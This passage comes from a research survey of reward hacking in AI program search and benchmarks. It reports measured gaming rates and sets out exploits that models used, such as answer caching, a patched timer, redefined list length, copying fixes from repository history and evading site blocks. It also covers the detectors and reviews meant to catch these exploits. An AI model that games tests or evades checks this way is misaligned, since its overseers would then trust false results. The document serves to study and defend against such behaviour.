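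Separate processes help because the operating system gives each its own memory. SOL-ExecBench runs every candidate in a new process, so nothing one candidate changes can affect the next. It computes the correct answers outside that process but then sends them to it, and the candidate can also access the timing functions. The harness therefore checks before and after each run that the critical functions are still at their original memory addresses. It also counts active threads to detect work that a candidate has moved into the background.

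RealisticTritonBench runs the timer and the accuracy test in processes that the kernel can't modify, and both measure a complete AI model with the new kernel installed. If a kernel hides work in another stream, either the delay increases the model's response time or the result arrives too late and corrupts the model's output.

Timing a whole model makes a kernel's speedup harder to measure, because one kernel may account for little of the total time. If a kernel takes up 5% of the model's running time, making it twice as fast shortens the total by only 2.5%, which normal variation between runs could hide. A search that needs to detect small improvements would get a much weaker signal from this harness than from timing the kernel alone.

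Evaluators time the same calculation many times to get a reliable average. A kernel can exploit this by caching the answer from the first run and returning it on every later run. Some kernels detect a repeated input by its memory address, so SOL-ExecBench copies the inputs before each timed run and shifts their addresses by 256 bytes. It also clears the GPU's cache, a small store of recently used data, so that a kernel can't benefit from anything left there by the previous run.

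A copied input still has the same values, so a kernel could recognise it by looking at a few of them. The evaluator could prevent this by using new random values for every timed run and checking the outputs of those runs. If the timed outputs weren't checked, a kernel could compute correctly during the correctness test and return an old answer while the timer was running. Checking every timed output takes extra computation, but the evaluator can do it after the timer stops, so it needn't distort the measurement.

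Isolation can also exclude legitimate optimizations. SOL-ExecBench forbids extra streams and acknowledges that some kernels may then be unable to match the baseline. It accepts this because large AI models usually gain little from using several streams.

### What isolation leaves open

Random test inputs expose a faulty kernel only if they include values for which its output is wrong. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had written a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged. The test inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the kernel passed with a speedup of 374. Its output is wrong only for negative numbers, so testing more inputs from the same range would not have exposed it.

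The researchers added hidden tests that multiply the standard inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. They kept the input sizes fixed because they regard tuning a kernel to a particular size as legitimate. They also compared the kernels with a faster PyTorch setting that uses the GPU's specialised matrix hardware. With both changes, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. On tasks that chain several operations together, nearly all of the drop came from the faster baseline. The hidden tests mattered more on single operations, where they lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before the baseline was changed.

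A loose tolerance can also let wrong outputs pass an otherwise secure harness. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) gives the example of a softmax with 393,216 numbers in each row. The numbers in a row add up to 1, so they average about 0.0000025. KernelBench allows an error of 0.01 for low-precision calculations, so an output of all zeros would pass. One kernel reached a speedup of 283 times by filling in only 0.3% of its output, and its rows added up to 0.0026 instead of 1. Clearing the memory block with zeros beforehand would not have stopped this kernel, because zeros count as correct here. The tolerance has to depend on the size of the correct answer.

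Isolation also cannot keep a candidate away from software it needs to run. *CANN Bench* gives special attention to submissions that call the same operation from the library installed on the evaluator's machine instead of doing the work themselves. A kernel has legitimate uses for parts of that software, so the evaluator has to decide which calls to allow. Some submissions to SOL-ExecBench disguised what they ran by storing compiled machine code as ordinary text and loading it during the run, so that a review of the source code would miss it.

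SOL-ExecBench adds an LLM judge that reads each submission before it runs. The judge and the runtime checks together rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common reason was that a kernel calculated at lower precision than the task required and then converted the result back. Running the kernel in a separate process cannot prevent this, because the kernel does it within its own code. The main defence is a tighter error tolerance, and the benchmark allows lower precision where the result is still accurate enough.

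## How often it happens and whether stronger models do it more

SOL-ExecBench rejected 14.5% of its submissions, but it doesn't follow that models game 14.5% of kernel tasks. A measured gaming rate mixes three quantities. Opportunity, $o$, is the share of tasks with an exploit within the model's reach. Tendency, $t$, is how often the model uses an exploit when it could. Detection, $d$, is how often the detector notices. If the detector raises no false alarms,

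$$\text{measured rate} = o \times t \times d.$$

Suppose 16% of tasks have an exploit. If a model games half of those tasks and the detector catches half the cases, its measured gaming rate is 4%. If a second model games only a quarter of them and the detector catches every case, its measured rate is also 4%, although the first model games twice as many tasks.

### Measuring the quantities separately

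The 16% is the share of tasks that models could exploit when told to try. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models 1,968 command-line tasks and told them to pass the tests without solving the tasks. They used an LLM judge to discard any legitimate solutions. The models found exploits in 323 tasks. One of these tasks required the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions, and one exploit replaced the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines.

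The models couldn't read the checking code, so a better-informed or more capable model would probably find exploits in more tasks. Because the researchers told the models to cheat, the 16% doesn't measure how often they would cheat unprompted.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues studied models' tendency to game scores, using exploits that take little skill. In one of their eight settings, an agent has to answer a set of questions, but the file for one question is empty. The evaluator checks only that every answer exists and has the right format, so the agent can get full marks by making up an answer to that question.

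Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks rewards a model for reaching correct answers. In all four pairs of models compared before and after this training, the trained model gamed more often, by between 32% and 170%. The increase averaged 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others. Giving a model more time to think had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the error bars overlapped. Ability still affected the results, because some models struggled so much with the harder settings before the training that they never got far enough to cheat.

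The measured rate of cheating can depend heavily on how closely evaluators inspect the runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites two earlier audits of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. One found cheating in 0.3% of logs and the other in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and audited every run individually. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution. Closer inspection explains only part of the difference, because the audits also covered different models and used different denominators.

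In the same study, the strictest warning against cheating cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after a warning, but each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so the increases may be noise.

### Vesper's circle-packing runs

The most direct evidence about program search comes from Vesper, a search agent that Ishibashi and colleagues built at the Japanese company NEC and tested on the 26-circle puzzle. Unlike most search agents, Vesper uses coding agents, which can read files, run the evaluator and debug a program before submitting it. Each search could use up to 40 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

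After the evaluator scores a candidate, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the puzzle or exploits the scoring. Vesper bars the candidates it flags from becoming parents. The researchers ran searches with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex and the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, and in some of them the agents could also query a database of earlier attempts. These are the averages over two runs with the reviewer switched on, along with the best score from either run:

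| Model | Database | Candidates | Flagged as gamed | Best accepted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |

(The paper's text instead gives 29 of 352 candidates, or 8.2%, for GPT-5.2-Codex. That may be the count from one of the two runs without the database.)

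The reviewer was always GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, so the weaker model was checking the stronger one's work as well as its own, and it could have missed gaming in either. However, the runs without a reviewer point the same way. GPT-5.2-Codex reached raw scores above $10^{10}$, while Mini never scored above 2.63598. No valid packing can reach even 3. The circles have a total area of at most 1, so the squares of their radii add up to at most $1/\pi$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

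$$\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i \;\le\; \sqrt{26\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}} \approx 2.88.$$

GPT-5.2-Codex's programs had therefore broken the scoring, whether or not the model meant them to.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more evaluation hacks. The difference between these two models looks real, as far as one puzzle can show, but two models from one company are too few to establish a trend. Another reason for caution is that GPT-5.2-Codex's rate was twice as high with the database as without it, on the same puzzle with the same reviewer. With two runs per setting, this could be luck, or the agents may have copied tricks that the reviewer had let through. Ishibashi and colleagues also count hard-coded outputs as hacks, so some of the rejected packings may have been valid.

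The gaming did little damage to the final result. When the researchers ran GPT-5.2-Codex without a reviewer and threw out every score above 3 at the end, the best remaining packing scored 2.63599, as good as the best one found with a reviewer. Mini did slightly worse with a reviewer than without one. Mini never gamed the score, so the reviewer had nothing to catch and used tokens that could have gone toward more candidates.

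### Looking up the answer

In 2025, METR found that OpenAI's o3 model gamed 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Zhong and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that hand-written tests are fragile. The rate can be much higher on individual tasks. In *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, an engineer's week-long replication, o3 gamed all ten runs of a task about speeding up training. Clarifying the instructions made no difference, but adding what the author calls a more situational instruction cut the count to three in ten.

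*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a 2026 study by Jain at the coding-tool company Cursor, measured gaming by its effect on scores. It used SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real bugs from public software projects. The projects' developers have already fixed these bugs, so an agent can sometimes find the answer online or in the project's stored history. Jain ran the benchmark in a standard harness and again in a strict one, which deletes the history before the agent starts and blocks internet access except to a list of sites that supply software packages.

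Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 percentage point in the strict harness. Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting fell 14.1 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell 20.7 points, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor had little to gain from publishing the largest drop for its own product, although it promotes its own benchmark, built from private code, as an alternative to public ones.

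The drop in score measures how much the answers helped, not how often a model looked them up. Jain also had another model audit 731 runs by Opus 4.8, and it judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix. That is about 55% of all tasks, but the score fell by only 14 points when the model couldn't access the answers. If the remaining tasks came out the same way in both harnesses, Opus 4.8 could fix without help roughly three-quarters of the bugs whose fixes it had retrieved. Opus 4.6 may also have looked up many answers it didn't need. The strict harness also blocks legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation, so part of a drop may have nothing to do with gaming.

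Jain concludes that newer and more sophisticated models game far more. A second benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, supports this for Anthropic's models. At maximum effort, scores dropped by 0.3 points for Opus 4.6, 4.3 for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 for Opus 4.8. But Jain acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lost slightly less than the older GPT-5.4 at the same effort settings. Composer 2.5 doesn't fit the pattern either, since it lost 7.5 points despite being weaker than Opus 4.6 when neither could look anything up (71.6% against 76.1%). A weaker model has more to gain from each answer it finds, so a large drop can reflect low ability as well as frequent gaming.

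Prompts mattered here too. Attempts to game the benchmark became more common when Cursor told the models to keep working without stopping.

### Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published results that seem to show the opposite. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports, for 20 models, the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, among the strongest models available, cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

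*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate, at 62.8%, followed by xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, but the newer Opus 5.5 did so in 4.1%.

Small differences between models mean little because each model's rate is an average over only 25 scenarios. A single scenario in which a model always cheats adds 4 points, which is nearly all of Opus 5.5's rate. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Uncertainty of that size can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

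Other evidence suggests that newer models can behave better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to get around controls or take destructive actions in realistic work settings. This result comes from OpenAI's own tests, which are weaker evidence than an outside comparison.

### Whether the results conflict

Vesper and Cursor found more gaming in some stronger models, but Gray Swan found very little in the strongest. These findings are compatible because the studies differ in how hard the exploits are to find, how the developers had trained the models, and the type of task.

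Finding an exploit takes more skill in some tests than in others. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent has to free up space in shared storage and can reach its target by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team is still using. Any competent agent can do that. To get a circle-packing score above $10^{10}$ in Vesper, a program has to make the evaluator accept an impossible result, and a weak model may never write such a program. Stronger models therefore gain more opportunities to exploit the test in Vesper than in the storage task.

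Training can change how many of those opportunities a model takes. In *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models on examples of mild gaming, and the rate of successful gaming on tasks where it would do serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The gaming generalised further in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Model size may not be the cause, though. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that gaming generalised from one coding problem to another much more readily in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models than in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models.

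If developers can train a habit of gaming into a model, they can presumably train it out, and the low rates for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models may reflect this. But Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising the gaming a monitor detects can teach a model to game in ways the monitor misses. In the formula above, $t$ would stay high while $d$ fell, and the measured rate would be the same as if the model had stopped gaming. Gray Swan's published results don't show that this happened to GPT-6.2 Astra, but a low rate alone can't rule it out.

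The type of task also matters. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point in Cursor's strict harness, a possible sign that it rarely gamed that test, but MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes METR's finding that it tried to game an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark in about 80% of its attempts. The figures aren't comparable, because METR counted attempts and Cursor measured changes in score, but no single "gaming rate" for Opus 4.6 could describe both results.

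Broad claims that models cheat often or rarely tend not to hold on other tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five of the leading models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks. But when *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, one of Anthropic's Claude models never took a shortcut.

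Stronger models can probably find more exploits, and training probably largely determines how many of them they use. The evidence that stronger models find more exploits in program search is thin, since it comes mainly from Vesper's two models. The evidence is still enough to reject the idea that gaming always rises with ability, because Opus 5.5 and the newer Gemini models would be exceptions.

### A comparison that could decide it

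A better experiment would give every model the same opportunities to game the score and use the same detection method for all of them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) comes close by planting known exploits in command-line tasks. Every model faces the same planted exploits, and a program can check whether the model used one, without relying on an LLM judge.

Researchers could separate ability from tendency by running each model on these tasks twice, once with an instruction to find an exploit and once with an ordinary request to do the work. Suppose an older model finds exploits in 20% of tasks when told to look and uses them in 10% of ordinary runs, while a newer model finds them in 60% and uses them in 12%. The newer model games slightly more often, but it uses only a fifth of the exploits it can find, while the older one uses half. Researchers could also plant exploits of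 varying difficulty and compare versions of the same model with and without training against gaming, which would show how much of the difference comes from that training. A model might still recognise the planted exploits as a test and behave better than usual.

For program search, the experiment would also need to have every model generate the same number of candidate programs and count the searches that a gamed program wins, because even a low rate per candidate can make a gamed program likely in a long search. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate applied to each candidate independently, a search of 500 candidates would have a 98% chance of producing at least one gamed program.

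## Manual inspection of winning solutions

A long search produces far more code than anyone can read, so people usually inspect only the programs that score best. A full inspection has six steps:

1. Notice that a score is implausibly good.
2. Compare it with a known limit, such as a mathematical bound or the top speed of the hardware.
3. Look at the object the program produced, such as a packing or a polygon.
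4. Read the program's code.
5. Read the search trace to see how the program came about.
6. Run the program again under changed conditions.

Reviewers can often stop at step 2, because an impossible score is enough to reject a solution. But a program can pass several steps and fail a later one. For example, a solution that an agent copied from the internet may be correct code with a believable score, and only the trace shows the copying.

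### Implausible scores and hardware limits

The agents in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) wrote GPU kernels, and the reported speedups in some early runs exceeded 1,000×. The researchers recognised these as exploits and added rules against gaming to every agent's prompt. Nobody on the project reviews the kernel code, so a gamed kernel with a believable speedup would be much harder to notice.

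A surprising score proves on its own that a result is invalid only if the score is physically impossible. For example, a GPU kernel that has to move $D$ bytes to and from memory that can transfer $B$ bytes per second can't finish in less than $D/B$ seconds.

Suppose a kernel applies the ReLU operation to a billion numbers of 4 bytes each. It has to read 4 gigabytes and write 4 gigabytes. NVIDIA's H100 GPU can move 3.35 terabytes per second, so the minimum time is

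$$\frac{8 \times 10^{9}}{3.35 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.0024 \text{ seconds, or } 2.4 \text{ milliseconds.}$$

If the evaluator reports 0.1 milliseconds, the data would have had to move 24 times as fast as the hardware allows. Either the timing is wrong or the kernel skipped some of the work.

Arithmetic also takes time, so a kernel's runtime can't be shorter than the time needed to move the data or to do the arithmetic, whichever is longer. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100. Moving the data takes at least 0.03 milliseconds and the 137 billion arithmetic operations take at least 0.14, so any time below 0.14 milliseconds is impossible. Even good kernels rarely get near this limit, so the lab advises a closer look at any that do.

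The same reasoning works when only the speedup is known. The ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged ran 374 times as fast as PyTorch's. If it had moved all the data, PyTorch would have been using less than 0.3% of the GPU's memory bandwidth, which is hard to believe for such a simple operation on a large array.

Reviewers have to calculate the limit on a kernel's speed from the work that the task requires, which may be less than the reference program does. For example, PyTorch's code for multiplying by a diagonal matrix also multiplied all the zeros. If reviewers had based the limit on that code, they could have rejected the legitimate kernel that skipped them.

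*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 722 code-optimisation tasks, treats a running time as suspect only if it implies more than twice the peak memory bandwidth. This check and several other automatic ones picked out 54 of 10,633 submissions for a person to read. The factor of two makes false alarms less likely, but a kernel that skipped half the data and moved the rest at full speed would pass the bandwidth check.

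Checks against hardware limits also miss exploits that bring modest gains. Low-precision calculation, the most common exploit in *SOL-ExecBench*, accounted for 259 kernels, or 6.4% of all submissions. Such a kernel can run faster than it should and still be well within the hardware's limits.

### What the mathematicians looked at

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports a Google DeepMind study of 11 university mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems. In three months, they ran more than 2,300 experiments. One experiment could generate tens of thousands of programs, many over 1,000 lines long.

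The mathematicians mostly judged progress without reading the programs. They looked at a chart of the best score over time, the mathematical objects the programs built, and pictures of those objects. The chart helped them distinguish a real change of strategy from small gains that could be luck or rounding error.

Plotting a solution suits mathematicians, who know what a good construction should look like but may not be expert programmers. It can also be faster than reading code. A plot of AlphaEvolve's false counterexample to Erdős's polygon problem would have shown many of the vertices in almost the same place. But plots don't reveal very small errors, such as overlaps of 0.00001 in a circle packing.

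Gaming was a frequent problem. One participant said that when they thought the search was doing well, often "it was cheating". Another found a program that had defined its own list type and "updated the meaning of length". Python allows this, so an evaluator that checks the length of such a list can get any number the program is written to return. Counting the items one by one would give the true length.

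The researchers had tried to catch exploits before each search began. Users could first run a small test of the evaluator and starting program and look at the scores and pictures it produced. At this stage, a language model called a critique agent also reviewed the experiment. It was given instructions based on exploits that AlphaEvolve's developers had already seen, and it checked for similar weaknesses.

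According to the researchers, the critique agent was effective at finding common exploits, but other exploits still often appeared during the search. This is to be expected, because the agent knew only about past exploits and did its review before the search had written any candidates. The paper doesn't report how many exploits the agent caught or missed, and the researchers acknowledge having limited evidence that their tools work.

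The mathematicians therefore often started with a short run, watched what happened, fixed the specification and started again, and only later let a search run for days. They had no strict limits on computing power, but a group with a small budget might not be able to afford so many restarts.

### Reading the code

Zhang and colleagues wrote a checklist for LLM judges reviewing GPU kernels, but a person can use it too. The reviewer checks whether a kernel performs every operation in the original program, is correct for arbitrary inputs, and handles unusual cases. The LLM judges can answer "uncertain" when they can't tell from the code alone.

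Reading a program's code with arbitrary inputs in mind can expose gaming even when the program passes every test at a believable speed. One HPCAgent-Bench task was to find the first number in a list that was above a threshold. The code that generated the test lists always put the only such number between 40% and 70% of the way along, and the agents could read that code. Twelve of their final programs searched this stretch first and looked at the whole list only if they found nothing there.

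These programs were right on every list the generator could produce, but they would return the wrong match on a list that also contained an earlier one. A reader who remembers that the task asks for the *first* match can see the mistake in a few lines of code.

Reading a whole 1,000-line program is slow, but a reviewer with a search trace can find where the score jumped and read only that change. Winning programs tend to have few ancestors, so there are usually only a few changes to read.

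### Poolside's weekend jump

When the search uses coding agents, the trace can also include every command an agent ran. Adams, Patankar and Martin describe in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* how such records explained a strange result at the AI company Poolside.

During a training run, the company's Laguna M.1 model improved its score on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Pro by 20% over one weekend, to about 64%. That would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The staff suspected gaming because its scores on other benchmarks had not risen as sharply. The run used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so a successful trick can become dominant in training much as it can in a program search.

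The traces showed that the model had found the developers' own fixes in the projects' stored history, which the benchmark had not cleared of later changes. Reading the submitted code might not have revealed the copying, because a copied fix still works.

Poolside removed the later history from the tasks and worked with the benchmark's creators to correct the public version. Adams and colleagues found similar gaps in several related benchmarks. They don't report the model's corrected score, so it isn't clear how much of the rise was real.

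Further reading of the traces showed that agents also looked for solutions on GitHub. When Poolside blocked that site, the agents tried web archives and sites that distribute software packages. Blocking GitHub was difficult because the harness needed it to install software.

Some cases remained hard to judge even with a full trace. On a graphics task, an agent found a published program for a similar problem and took inspiration from it without directly copying it. Adams and colleagues decline to call this outright cheating, because adapting the solution to a similar problem is an important programming skill.

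A trace can also reveal attempts at gaming that leave no sign in the final program. In HPCAgent-Bench, one agent tried to infer the size of the hidden test inputs from the speedup, the only information the scoring tool returned. It submitted a program that paused for a time calculated from that size. The attempt did not help, because the final test used different inputs, and the agent's final program was no faster than the original.

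Reviewers need to read what an agent did as well as its explanations. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that models often didn't mention cheating in their written reasoning. When the institute asked the models about it afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

### CAISI's transcript review

Reading every transcript of an agent's messages and commands by hand soon becomes impractical. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts from a set of tests. Many would fill dozens of printed pages. At ten minutes each, one person would need more than six months of full-time work to read them all.

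The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, had the same problem when it searched its old evaluations for cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes its approach, in which three language models review each transcript. They receive the agent's score, information about the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples. Each model rates its confidence that cheating occurred from 1 to 10 and points to the relevant messages. CAISI reports cases with an average confidence of 5 or more, and people checked every successful case that it published.

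CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" AI reviewers that flag, for instance, every internet search, because people can discard false alarms but may never see a case that no reviewer flagged. CAISI used three models as reviewers, and their disagreements helped it find unclear rules. Telling the models the intended solution made them much more reliable, especially on hacking challenges, where organisers hide the answers in many ways.

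Hamin and Edelman report that agents succeeded by cheating in 0.3% of logs on the Cybench hacking challenges and 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, in which agents have to attack a server through a specified weakness. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, agents looked up later versions of the code in 0.1% of logs and gamed the tests in 0.2%. These figures are lower bounds and come from models released in 2025 or earlier.

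In one CVE-Bench case, GPT-4o was supposed to use the specified weakness to make the server stop responding. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server was overwhelmed. The evaluator checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so the agent passed.

Attempts to game the benchmark failed much more often than they succeeded. All 14 models that CAISI tested on Cybench tried to guess at least one answer, and CAISI found no correct guesses. An inspection of only the winning solutions would have missed this behaviour.

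The review also exposed problems with CAISI's own rules. The CVE-Bench instructions forbade agents from looking up any additional information about the weakness, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download and study the server's source code. CAISI rewrote the rule to allow this, and clearer rules led to fewer false alarms. It also decided to run its coding tests without internet access.

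### Rerunning under changed conditions

Rerunning a program on new inputs can show how much of its score came from an exploit. Budanaz and colleagues deliberately weakened their benchmark by using the same inputs every time. An agent's program for summing a list of numbers then appeared to run 5,309 times as fast as the original, because it cached its first answer and reused it. On new inputs it was still 20 times as fast, so the agent had also made a large legitimate improvement.

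The reviewer has to change the feature of the test that the program exploits. New lists from the same generator would not have exposed the programs that searched the middle of the list first. Budanaz and colleagues had to change the generator so that it also placed a match earlier in the list. Of the 84 programs they graded for this task, 33 then failed because of the earlier match.

Changing the test environment too much can make honest programs fail. When Budanaz and colleagues moved programs to a different type of machine, 29% of the C programs could not be tested fairly because they used instructions specific to the original processor. The team excluded these programs instead of marking them wrong.

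### What inspection misses

People often disagree about what counts as gaming. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) recommends using several human reviewers for subjective judgements and measuring how well they agree. Ideally, the reviewers shouldn't know what an automatic detector decided or what result the researchers expect. PERFOPT-Bench fell well short of this, because a single expert decided the suspicious cases.

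Inspections tend to start with surprising successes. Poolside investigated because a score had risen by 20% over a weekend. If the same trick had added 2%, the staff might have taken it for ordinary progress. People are also less likely to question a result they were hoping for.

Dubois and colleagues therefore also suggest reading other runs, such as those that only just passed, those that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, and some that an automatic detector did not flag. A random sample can help, but it has to be large when gaming is rare. At Cybench's rate of 0.3%, a reviewer who read 100 random transcripts would have a 26% chance of seeing at least one case of successful gaming. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 1,000 transcripts.

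AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes, and says that, as far as it knows, no model has cheated successfully in the reported results. It acknowledges that this work slows its evaluations and that its methods may become less effective as models improve.

### Why reviewers start at the top

It makes sense to read the top-ranked programs first if the aim is to protect the result of a search. An exploit that raises a program's score also raises its rank, so gamed programs collect near the top. Suppose a search produces 1,000 programs, and 20 gamed ones are scattered at random among the top 100. On average, the top ten would include two gamed programs, compared with 0.2 in a random sample of ten from the whole search.

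Reviewers can also stop at the first program that passes. They have rejected everything above it, and everything below it has a lower score. If each of the top programs independently has a chance $g$ of being gamed, the average number they need to read is

$$\frac{1}{1-g},$$

which is only two when half of them are gamed. In an evolutionary search, the top programs are often relatives that share the same exploit, so the number could be much higher. But once reviewers have found the exploit in one program, they can search the others for the same code and reject them together.

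If reviewers wait until the end to read the code, most of the search may already have gone into refining an exploit that appeared early. The best legitimate program may then be one from the first few rounds that the search never developed further. A reviewer who reads the code after each large jump in the best score can catch the exploit while there is still time to fix the evaluator and restart.

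## Automatic detectors and their error rates

Automatic detectors can check every program in a search, including the many that no person will read. A detector's miss rate is the share of gamed programs it fails to flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate programs it flags. The detectors that need the least compute look for one specific sign of gaming. The most flexible detectors are language models that evaluate the code.

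### Google Cloud's code checks

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, part of the AlphaEvolve documentation, recommends four automatic checks and advises users to hide the scoring code from the model.

The evaluator first scans the candidate's Python code for forbidden operations. It converts the code into a syntax tree, which separates function calls from comments and text, and returns no score if the tree contains `sys`, `os`, `inspect`, `eval`, `exec`, `getattr` or `setattr`. A program could use these to reach files, examine the code that is running it, or execute code stored as text.

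The list has gaps. It leaves out `open`, Python's ordinary command for reading and writing files. A candidate can also make the timing function always return zero, much as some did in *SOL-ExecBench*, without using any of the seven names:

`time.perf_counter = lambda: 0.0`

The list type that redefined its own length also needs none of the seven banned terms. Banning more terms would catch more exploits, but the current seven already cause some legitimate programs to be rejected, such as one that uses `os` to count the available processor cores.

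The second check looks for changes to protected code. AlphaEvolve users mark the part of a file that the search may rewrite, and the evaluator confirms that everything outside the markers is unchanged. This catches an edited constraint or data loader. It can't catch changes that a program makes in memory, and it would miss the clock trick described above if that code were inside the permitted block.

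For the third check, the evaluator runs the program twice on the same input and compares the outputs. Google Cloud recommends this to catch programs that score well by luck. The check misses a program whose random seed is fixed at a lucky value, because both runs give the same output. It can also reject a legitimate program that searches for packings with random moves until its time runs out, since two such runs rarely end with the same packing.

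The fourth check is running time, and its reliability depends on the task. According to Google Cloud, a program that finishes in microseconds has probably stored its answer. But PyTorch needed only 13 microseconds for the original ReLU task in KernelBench, and in circle packing a stored answer may be acceptable. The check would also have missed the Codex programs that contained memorised verse numbers, because they did plenty of real work too.

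These checks take almost no compute, so an evaluator can apply them to every candidate. But the load balancer that dropped 97% of the experts could pass all four, as could a packing with slightly overlapping circles. Both exploit a flaw in the scoring formula, so neither needs to use a forbidden operation or access a protected file.

### Held-out tests and judges in EvilGenie

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three kinds of detector with human review. They gave 154 hard programming-contest problems to each of three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent worked for up to ten minutes in a folder where it could read and edit the test cases and the testing script. The researchers held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten.

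Nine of the problems were ambiguous, usually because the tests accepted only one of several correct answers. The other 145 were clear.

Edit detection flagged any change to the test files. Only Gemini changed them, deleting the testing script in five runs, always after its program had passed, and editing it in one run where the final program was correct anyway. All six flagged runs contained a real change, but none of the changes raised a score. The detector also missed every hardcoded answer, because hardcoding doesn't change the test files.

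The held-out tests flagged 14 programs that passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Human reviewers found that seven were gamed, three were heuristics that work on many cases but not in general, and four were legitimate programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

By the paper's breakdown, human review found 14 gamed runs, and the held-out tests caught seven of them. Three others failed even the visible tests, so a program search would discard them for their low scores, though they still matter to anyone studying how models behave. The remaining four, including Gemini's run with the edited script, passed all the tests.

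The LLM judges did better. Each judge received the problem and the final program and classified the program as gamed, heuristic or legitimate. On the clear problems, GPT-5 caught every gamed program from Codex and Claude Code and raised one false alarm. When a program failed only held-out tests and GPT-5 classified it as legitimate, human reviewers always agreed, so those tests added little to GPT-5's verdicts.

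This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only four of the Codex and Claude Code programs on clear problems were gamed. A judge that misses 30% of gamed programs would still catch all four about a quarter of the time ($0.7^4 = 0.24$). The reviewers also focused on programs that at least one detector had flagged and only spot-checked the rest, so they could have overlooked a gamed program that every detector missed.

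The held-out tests were also a weak version of the method because they came from the same suite as the visible tests. For SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues instead wrote tests that combine features.

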